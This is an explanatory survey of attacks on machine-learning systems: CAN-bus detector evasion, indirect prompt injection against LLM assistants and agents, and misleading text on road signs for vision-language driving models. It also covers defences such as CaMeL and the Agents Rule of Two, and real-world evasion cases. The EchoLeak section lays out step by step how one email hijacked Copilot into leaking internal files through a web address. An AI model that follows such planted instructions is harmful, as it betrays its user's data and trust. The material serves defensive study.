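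The results behind the averages also varied widely. In one black-box test, changes computed on a simple surrogate lowered detection from 100% to 15% for five of the six detectors. Changes computed on the same surrogate had no effect with another type of forged message. In some grey-box and black-box tests, the changes made the attack easier to detect.

Evading the detector can also make the attack ineffective. The algorithm sometimes made the forged messages so similar to normal traffic that they would have had practically the same effect on the car as no attack. The detection figures include these cases as successes for the attacker, so they overstate the danger.

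Timing is a further obstacle because CAN traffic moves too fast for an attacker to compute each change on the spot. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could prepare a sequence in advance and wait for a suitable moment. This worked well for two of the 12 message types they examined, whose values change slowly and keep returning to the same levels. For the other ten, the traffic rarely matched the situation the attacker had prepared for.

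An intruder may not need any of these calculations. One ordinary attack in the study silenced an ECU and replayed 25 of its earlier messages at the normal rate. Without any adversarial changes, the best detector caught 36% of these messages, four others caught between 21% and 27%, and the simplest caught almost none. The replayed messages were genuine except for their timing. A counter protected by message authentication would expose the replay immediately.

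Adversarial training could make the detectors more robust, but Longari and colleagues warn that it might also cause more false alarms, which could make a detector unusable in a car. Three of the six detectors already had this problem. Even in the tests with randomly altered messages, which are the easiest to detect, more than half of the messages each of them flagged were harmless. The study used recorded traffic rather than a moving car, so it couldn't show how the other ECUs would have reacted to the forged messages.

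## Language models that read text written by strangers

An attacker has to get close to a car or break into it to change what its driving model receives. An assistant built on a language model is much easier to reach, because its job includes reading what other people write. If it summarises an inbox, anyone who knows the email address can get text to the model, and if it searches the web, anyone with a website can do the same. These attackers don't need an account with the assistant, so account checks and rate limits don't stop them.

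### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. In a typical assistant, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then any text the software has fetched, such as emails or web pages. The software can mark the fetched text, and developers can train the model to give it less authority. But the model processes it all the same way, and nothing guarantees that a sentence in an email won't affect what the assistant does next.

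Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the text typed into the field, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that checking the format of the input doesn't work reliably for prompts, because natural language has no fixed structure.

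Prompt injection means placing instructions in text or images that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of the people it is supposed to obey. Early researchers assumed that the user typed these instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions in material that the model will probably retrieve.

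| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | The user | A third party |
| Access the attacker needs | An account | A place that the assistant will read |
| Does the attacker see the answers? | Yes | Usually not |
| What is mainly at risk | The developer's rules and hidden instructions | The user's data and permissions |

Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can publish it on a website, email it, put it in a code repository or hide it in an image. The attacker can also get users to copy it from a web page and paste it into the assistant. In tests with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, the instructions worked even when the user couldn't see them.

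This attack requires little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker usually can't see whether an attempt worked on the victim's assistant, but can often subscribe to the same product and test attempts on their own inbox.

### EchoLeak: from an outside email to internal files

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker couldn't query Copilot and had no access inside the organisation. The attack, called EchoLeak, had five steps.

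| Step | Access it required | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails an employee | The employee's address | A classifier for injected instructions, which the wording evaded |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal files | The employee's own read access, which Copilot uses | None that kept outside text apart from internal files |
| Copilot puts internal data into a web address in its answer | Influence over the answer, through the email | A link filter with a gap |
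| The employee's software loads that address automatically | The software's normal network connection | A list of approved domains, with a gap |
| The data arrive at the attacker's server | A server | None |

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a commercial product, though there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

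Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a list of its tools would not have shown how data could leave the company. The data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external emails separate from internal documents in the prompt. Blocking outside content from loading in answers would also have stopped this attack, however persuasive the email was.

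### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

An agent is an assistant that can take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, through software tools. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that developers can't yet reliably prevent prompt injection and limits the damage instead. It says that within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
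- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents the theft but also limits what the assistant can do.

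| Property removed | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads emails only from trusted senders | Help with emails from new contacts |
| B | The agent has no access to the real inbox | Most of the reason for having the assistant |
| C | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

These restrictions can still fail. A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text, and Meta warns that users may approve a request without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent less serious effects, such as false information in a summary. It can also be hard to apply, as EchoLeak suggests, because a developer who overlooks one outgoing connection may wrongly conclude that an agent lacks property C.

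An agent hijacked by text it reads still acts with its user's valid login, so ordinary access control isn't enough to stop it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Operators therefore need separate limits on the agent's actions, ideally tailored to the current task.

One way to set such limits is a tool filter, in which a language model selects the tools the user's task requires before the agent reads any outside text. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared this with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to planted text meant to hijack them. All runs used GPT-4o.

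| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier also blocked many ordinary tasks. The agent completed slightly more tasks with the tool filter, but with only 76 test tasks, that increase could easily be chance. The filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the user's task also needs. For example, an agent that pays bills must be able to make payments, and a forged invoice can give it the wrong account number.

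Users can also make attacks more likely to succeed by giving vague instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent doing banking tasks. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task.

Human approval can help with the remaining risky actions, but it is more reliable when software enforces it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a written policy that tells the model when to ask the user before acting. In workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Those tests measured unintended actions rather than attacks, and a hijacked model might ignore the policy. It couldn't skip an approval step built into the payment software.

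Frequent requests for approval also lead people to click "yes" automatically. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose three levels of checks. The agent could read non-sensitive data after a basic check, would ask for a quick confirmation before making risky changes to the user's own files, and would need stronger approval for irreversible actions such as wire transfers.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

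Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this design with a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him that a meeting is at 3 pm. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the chat messages. It writes a short program that will read the channel, extract Bob's address and send him the message.
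2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an email address. This model has no tools and can't send instructions to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from an untrusted source.
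5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the action, the address and its tags. It then allows or blocks the action.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to delete the user's files. Even if the message fools the quarantined model, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that deletes them. The stranger can still trick the model into returning the wrong address for Bob. A strict policy would block a message to that address because the address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would also block a message to him unless the user approved it.

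Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that it stops almost every attack but also keeps the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero and the task completion rate from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *Twin Agent* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 41.5% to zero and task completion from 61.9% to 30.9%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.4% and a task completion rate of 40.4%.

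All four papers propose competing designs, so the researchers had little incentive to get the best possible results from CaMeL. *Twin Agent*, for example, gave the privileged model three attempts at a working program instead of the original ten, which lowered the completion rate from about 35%. Tallam and Miller cite a much higher figure, 67%, from CaMeL's original evaluation. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, since writing a correct program in advance is difficult.

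Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design, however good the model is. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the work without reading the email, which CaMeL prevents it from doing.

CaMeL also leaves some routes open to an attacker. It trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection if the user pastes in a stranger's text with hidden instructions. Tallam and Miller add that a summary can repeat an attacker's message to the user, who may then act on it. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the site's log can count the visits and learn the number. Using two models also takes longer, and Tallam and Miller estimate that it could add more than ten seconds to the processing of ten emails.

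Later work extends the design and finds new gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, for example to confirm that it gets approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for different situations before anything reads the screen. Since a misleading screen could still influence which branch runs, the system runs extra checks and stops if they indicate an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when several work together, because an injection that one agent reads can affect what another does.

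### Training and filtering

Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions, or add a filter that tries to detect them. Training leaves the agent's tools and data access unchanged, so it doesn't restrict what users can do the way CaMeL does. But both methods depend on a model recognising the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rate was above 90% against most of these defences.

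Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. The table gives results from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Most come from an indirect-attack benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Anthropic figures for that benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result.

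| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, in OpenAI's card | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
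| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two companies' cards, so the table can't show how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra. OpenAI's comparison used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, with Astra's safeguards on. The cards date from July and September 2026, and both companies released newer models that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

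OpenAI's tests also suggest that direct attacks are easier to resist than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. For Astra, the rates were 0.01% and 0.21%.

An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded within 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

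A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem for a widely used assistant. If 10,000 assistants read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 20 will do so. The harm depends on what those assistants can access. An assistant that can only summarise the page may give its user a misleading summary, but one that can also read private files and send messages may send those files to the attacker.

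Filters reduce the rate of successful attacks further, but sometimes the model also completes far fewer ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by *AutoDojo* still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The drop in completed tasks was roughly as large as CaMeL's in the rival groups' tests, but PIGuard doesn't give the same control over which actions a hijacked model can take.

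### Instructions on physical signs

A vision-language model can also read text through a camera, so a robot or vehicle that relies on such a model may follow instructions on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) created misleading signs for systems that handle emergency drone landings, driving and aerial object tracking. Their method searches for effective wording, then uses another model to generate the signs. They also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle.

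The attacker needs the same access as for an adversarial sticker, but the sign works through its wording instead of a pattern. Large letters stay readable from many distances and angles, and the model has learned to read them. People can read them too, which is a drawback for the attacker.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets. Told to drive ahead, the model turned right because a roadside billboard said "turn right". In another scene, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. These individual examples don't show how often such errors happen, but they illustrate why deciding which instructions to follow is harder for a vehicle than for an email assistant. An email assistant can usually treat a stranger's instructions as information to report, whereas a vehicle has to obey some signs put up by strangers.

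Planning everything in advance, as CaMeL does, is difficult on the road because a passenger can't list every closure and diversion before setting off. The system in the 2026 study instead checks the text against the rest of the scene. In a test with a drone choosing a rooftop to land on, the system rejected misleading text because people were visible at the site.

A designer could also restrict what the text can change. For example, a sign might be allowed to slow or stop the car, but the car would obey a sign telling it to turn only if the turn also matched the map and the planned route. That would defeat the billboard, but a fake "Road Closed" sign could still stop the car, as it would stop most human drivers.

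## How much access real attackers have had

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker a certain kind of access and measured what they could do with it. Evidence about how often outsiders have that access comes from people who work on AI systems and from attacks on real products.

### What 271 practitioners allowed

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and each respondent chose one project and said which parts of it a third party could access.

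| What a third party could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Submit queries and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit queries without seeing the outputs | 7.4% |
| Reach everything except the model's weights | 2.6% |
| Reach everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Reach everything | 1.8% |
| Rarer combinations | about 3% |
| Unknown, because the answers were incomplete | 25.1% |

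25.1% appears twice by coincidence. Excluding incomplete answers, the share that let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs rises from 33% to 44%, and the share that allowed nothing rises from 25% to 34%.

The conditions for a white-box evasion attack held in 4.1% of the projects, and those for a black-box attack held in 34.6%. The white-box figure is lower than the 7.7% of projects with public weights because an attacker also needs a way to submit inputs. In the 7.4% of projects that accepted queries but hid the outputs, an attacker could try transfer attacks but couldn't check whether they worked. Grosse and colleagues want researchers to study this situation more.

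### Allowed queries and assumed queries

The survey also asked how many queries in total a third party could make while the model was available. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest numbers of queries that published attacks had needed, taken from reviews of 11 evasion studies and 40 model-stealing studies.

| Queries over the model's lifetime | Respondents who allowed this many | Evasion studies that needed this many | Model-stealing studies that needed this many |
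|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most operators allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most evasion studies needed a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do. But the mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries is also possible where operators allow unlimited queries.

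Adding up the rows gives the share of respondents whose budgets each attack would fit. The median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues, with 11,550 queries, would fit the budgets of between 17% and 24% of respondents. The untargeted RayS attack, with 328 queries, would fit between 24% and 29%, so using about 35 times fewer queries adds at most 12 percentage points. An attack with fewer than 100 queries would fit between 29% and 44%, so the largest gain may come from going from 328 queries to below 100.

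Some of the 36.5% may allow a few queries rather than none, because the lowest answer in the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10". In reply to a different question, 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model at all.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups for AI practitioners. Their reported margin of error of about 6 percentage points assumes a random sample. About 77% of the respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America. Only about half of respondents said they had models in production, so some of the others were probably describing access they planned to give.

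The survey may also understate attackers' access. It grouped clients with employees rather than third parties, so the 34.6% may leave out products that anyone can buy and study. Respondents could report only the channels they knew about. They also did not state whether outsiders saw confidence scores or only labels, because that question had proved too specific for some kinds of AI system when it was tested.

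The 34.6% is the share of projects in which an outsider could start a black-box attack. An attacker would presumably benefit in fewer of them. Even if a model accepts unlimited queries, a later check may discard its mistakes, or a wrong answer may benefit no one.

Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the access respondents reported and their knowledge of security, AI or AI security. They suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. An internal forecasting tool, for instance, has no outside users to serve. Much of the protection shown in the table may therefore be a side effect of how companies use their models, and it could disappear when a company turns an internal tool into a public service.

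The survey answers date from 2023, before many companies connected language models to their email and files. No later survey of similar size appears to have measured access. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes newer interviews with industry professionals, but these cover their worries about attacks and how their backgrounds affect those worries.

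### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish between open, closed and "invisible" systems. An open system has public source code, as the driving software OpenPilot does. A closed system's code is not public, but users can choose the input and see the output. Some closed systems, such as Google Translate, are free to use without limit, while others charge a fee or cap the number of queries. An invisible system does not show its output to the people whose data it processes.

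People can have different levels of access to the same system. A company that subscribes to an email filter may not see how it works inside, but it can test messages on the filter and read the verdicts. A spammer who sends mail to that company learns little about how the filter classified it. This difference determines whether a query attack is possible, because such an attack relies on seeing how the system responds to chosen inputs.

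Research has concentrated on systems that are easy to reach. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that were published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious motive. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), early papers hinted at real-world use without explaining how an attack would happen, and later attacks "remain theoretical". Apruzzese and colleagues are more positive about recent work, and found that a growing number of papers limit the attacker's knowledge or queries.

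### Facebook's four layers against spam

Facebook's defences against spam are one of the invisible systems that Apruzzese and colleagues describe in detail. Suppose that a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. A typical research paper would give the spammer one image classifier to fool and let them see its verdict. The real spammer has to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script is behind the action. It stops attacks that send many queries in a short time.
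2. The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, which excludes many fake and stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, for example how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
4. The application layer examines the content with deep-learning models, such as nudity detectors. Most academic attacks address only this layer.

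A spammer whose post fails usually can't tell which layer of defense stopped it. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait to see what happens next. It may also respond differently to the same picture at different times. A perturbation that fools the nudity detector is useless if the account looks fake, and the spammer may wrongly conclude that the perturbation failed.

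One of the paper's authors works for Meta, so the description is probably accurate, but it includes no figures on how many spammers get through. It shows that the usual query attack doesn't fit this system, though the system may still be easy to evade by other means.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A second case concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to look for logos and login forms. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated the 40 most common targets and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

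The phishers had mostly used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other elements on 20. On 16 pages they left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, although they say they can't be certain. They have published all 100 screenshots, so others can check their reading.

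The selection of pages weakens the result. A perturbation that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have reviewed it. The sample therefore consists of attacks that worked only partly, and more sophisticated attacks may be missing.

The case also can't show whether phishers preferred simple tricks or had no alternative. To see the detector's verdict, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Few could have run a query attack under those conditions.

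### A contest with unlimited queries

In a 2021 evasion contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that seven detectors would miss them, without changing how the pages looked. For every query, a detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and an evasion counted if that probability was below 0.1. Queries were unlimited, but ties were broken in favor of the team that had used fewer.

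Four teams each got all ten pages past all seven detectors, for a total of 70 evasions per team. The table uses the counts that Apruzzese and colleagues report.

| Final rank | Queries | Queries per evasion | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 4.6 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 8.7 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 143 | 42 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, say they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries. They then saw how few queries the leading team had used and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth team probably automated most of its work.

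The number of queries is a poor measure of how much labour these attacks took. One person took third place and finished in 12 days, while the two winners submitted their last pages after 42 days. A criminal who pays for labour and faces no query limit might well prefer the third or fourth approach. The contest's rules encouraged the leading teams to save queries rather than labour, so their methods are weak evidence of what attackers with free access would choose. They do show that people with enough expertise can evade a detector in about five queries per page, which is too few for any rate limit in ordinary use to stop.

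### Cylance and Proofpoint

Raff and colleagues describe two well-known attacks on security products that depended on access the vendor had provided. One was on the antivirus product Cylance, which combined a machine-learning detector with a list of features that mark trusted software, to reduce false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the product to find the list. When they added strings from it to malicious files, the detector rated the files harmless.

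The attack on Cylance's product was possible because the company sold it to home users, so anyone could get a copy and test it without query limits. The researchers didn't need gradients. People fighting spam had known about the same weakness since at least 2005 from the "good word" attack, in which a spammer adds harmless words to a message. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies when a vendor can't take back the copies it has sold.

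Proofpoint's spam filter ran on equipment that attackers didn't control, but it wrote metadata into the emails it processed. In a transfer attack, researchers collected this metadata, trained a surrogate copy of the filter on it and used the copy to design messages that the real filter misjudged. Anyone with a mailbox behind the filter could presumably have gathered the same information. If the metadata had been removed before delivery, an attacker could have learned only whether each message arrived.

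Raff and colleagues rate the risk to Proofpoint's customers as low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of its detection system. They cite the company's own response for this, so the assessment is not independent. However, the attack meant that only those other parts were left to evade.

### Demonstrations and crimes

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. Raff and colleagues reviewed its case studies and excluded those that lacked independent documentation or relied on human effort alone. They added some well-known research papers, which gave them eight cases.

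| Case | Who was behind it | Access that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Researchers, who told the vendor | A copy of the product |
| Proofpoint | Researchers, who told the vendor | Metadata in processed emails |
| Copying a translation model | Academics | A query interface |
| Hat with a printed pattern that hinders face recognition | Academics | The scene in front of the camera |
| Sound that fools a voice check | Academics | The microphone, in a known room |
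| Leaked code and training data of a face-recognition service | Outsiders, who found the leak | A badly configured web service |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's results | Microsoft, which denied it | Users' searches, through browsers and extensions |
| Chinese tax-office fraud | Criminals | The video feed from their own phone |

The tax fraud is the only clear crime in the table, and the criminals replaced the whole video instead of perturbing it. Each of the other cases is a demonstration by researchers, the discovery of an exposure, or a dispute between two companies about what had happened. A demonstration proves that the access existed, but not that a criminal would have found the attack worthwhile.

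The newest of these cases are from 2021, so they provide no evidence about assistants that read text written by strangers. They also predate the copying of Claude models that Anthropic reported, in which the copiers had far more query access than almost any published evasion attack needs.

### Why records of gradient-based attacks are scarce

In August 2022, the AI Incident Database contained more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues found two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. There are three plausible explanations for the gap between the prediction and the search results, and more than one could be true.

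Attackers may lack the access they need. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument for systems that detect network intrusions, since outsiders don't have the model's gradients and can't query it as they would an online service. Raff and colleagues think the difficulty of white-box attacks is probably why nobody has observed them in the wild. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew a similar lesson from a test attack on machine-learning systems at Microsoft, where access control and permissions remained the most important protection.

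Lack of access can explain at most part of why the survey's figure for white-box attacks is only 4.1%. About one respondent in six allowed unlimited queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps with machine-learning models left those models unprotected, so anyone with the app could extract the weights. If access were the only obstacle, gradient-based attacks on such apps should be fairly common.

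Attackers may instead have easier methods. Antivirus software is a good test of this, because malware authors can buy a copy and practise on it. According to Raff and colleagues, malware authors can evade modern products with "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents and require no machine learning. In an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable trace takes more resources than optimising an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Berlin has an interest in presenting his company's product as strong, but his argument about resources doesn't depend on whether it is.

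An attacker can also produce an adversarial example without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a commercial malware detector, but notes that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the ones that work. The scarcity of gradient-based attacks is therefore not evidence that evasion is rare, and the phishing pages suggest that it is common.

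Such attacks may also happen without anyone recognising or reporting them. When a filter misses a perturbed image, it leaves the same record as when it makes an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only the attacker could confirm how a particular page was made. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers. A company that notices an attack may still not report it in a useful form. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that the reporting and collection of AI security incidents lacked practical standards, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) addresses the same problem for compromised agents.

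The phishing sample allows a rough estimate of how many gradient-based attacks could have gone unseen. Suppose that all 100 pages used simple tricks. If 3% of the suspicious pages had come from gradient-based attacks, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 9,174 uncertain pages probably included about 200 suspicious ones, so roughly six gradient-based pages a month could have been missed in that group. The number among the pages that the detector confidently passed is unknown.

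When attackers have a copy of the product or can query it many times, the best explanation for why they rarely use adversarial algorithms is that easier methods work. Lack of access matters more for systems like Facebook's, where even a determined attacker can't run the usual algorithms. Poor reporting probably hides some cases, but it is unlikely to hide many in fields such as malware and phishing, where security companies examine suspicious samples every day and criminals have little reason to compute gradients while a blurred logo still evades detection.

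## Scoring feasibility and choosing between restricted access and a robust model

A manufacturer can't protect a vehicle equally well against every attack, so it has to judge which ones an outsider could realistically carry out. Car engineers use scoring schemes to make this judgment and to help decide which access routes to close. The scores don't show whether closing those routes is enough or whether the model itself has to resist attack.

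### How the attack-potential method works

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Engineers following it rate the harm an attack would do and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. An annex gives three example ways to rate feasibility, but the standard doesn't require any of them. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five things the attacker needs. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the standard's example values.

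| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the target) | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
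| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; custom-made: 7; several custom-made items: 9 |

A high total means a difficult attack. Totals up to 13 give a feasibility rating of "high", 14 to 19 "medium", 20 to 24 "low", and 25 or more "very low".

Sources assign different points to the same attack time. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses the scale from ISO/IEC 18045, the general security standard on which the car method is based, and gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. That seven-point difference is wider than the "medium" or "low" band, so the choice of scale alone can change a rating.

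### Two attacks on the same sign recogniser

Suppose a car reads traffic signs with a camera and a neural network on its driving computer. The infotainment unit, which has a cellular connection, shares a network with the driving computer, and nothing filters the traffic between them. One attacker breaks in through the cellular connection, reaches the driving computer and adds a perturbation to each camera image. Another attacker uses a public surrogate model to design a sticker and puts it on a sign.

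The manufacturer then segments the network by placing a gateway between the two units. The first attacker must now also get through the gateway, or else attach a device to the camera cable. The scores below are illustrative estimates for this imaginary car, and another analyst could justify different ones.

| Factor | Injection before segmentation | Injection through the gateway | Injection at the camera cable | Sticker |
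|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **33** | **29** | **11** |
| **Feasibility** | Medium | Very low | Very low | High |

When several paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one. Segmentation lowers the rating for injection from medium to very low, but the overall rating stays the same because the sticker attack was already more feasible and segmentation doesn't affect it.

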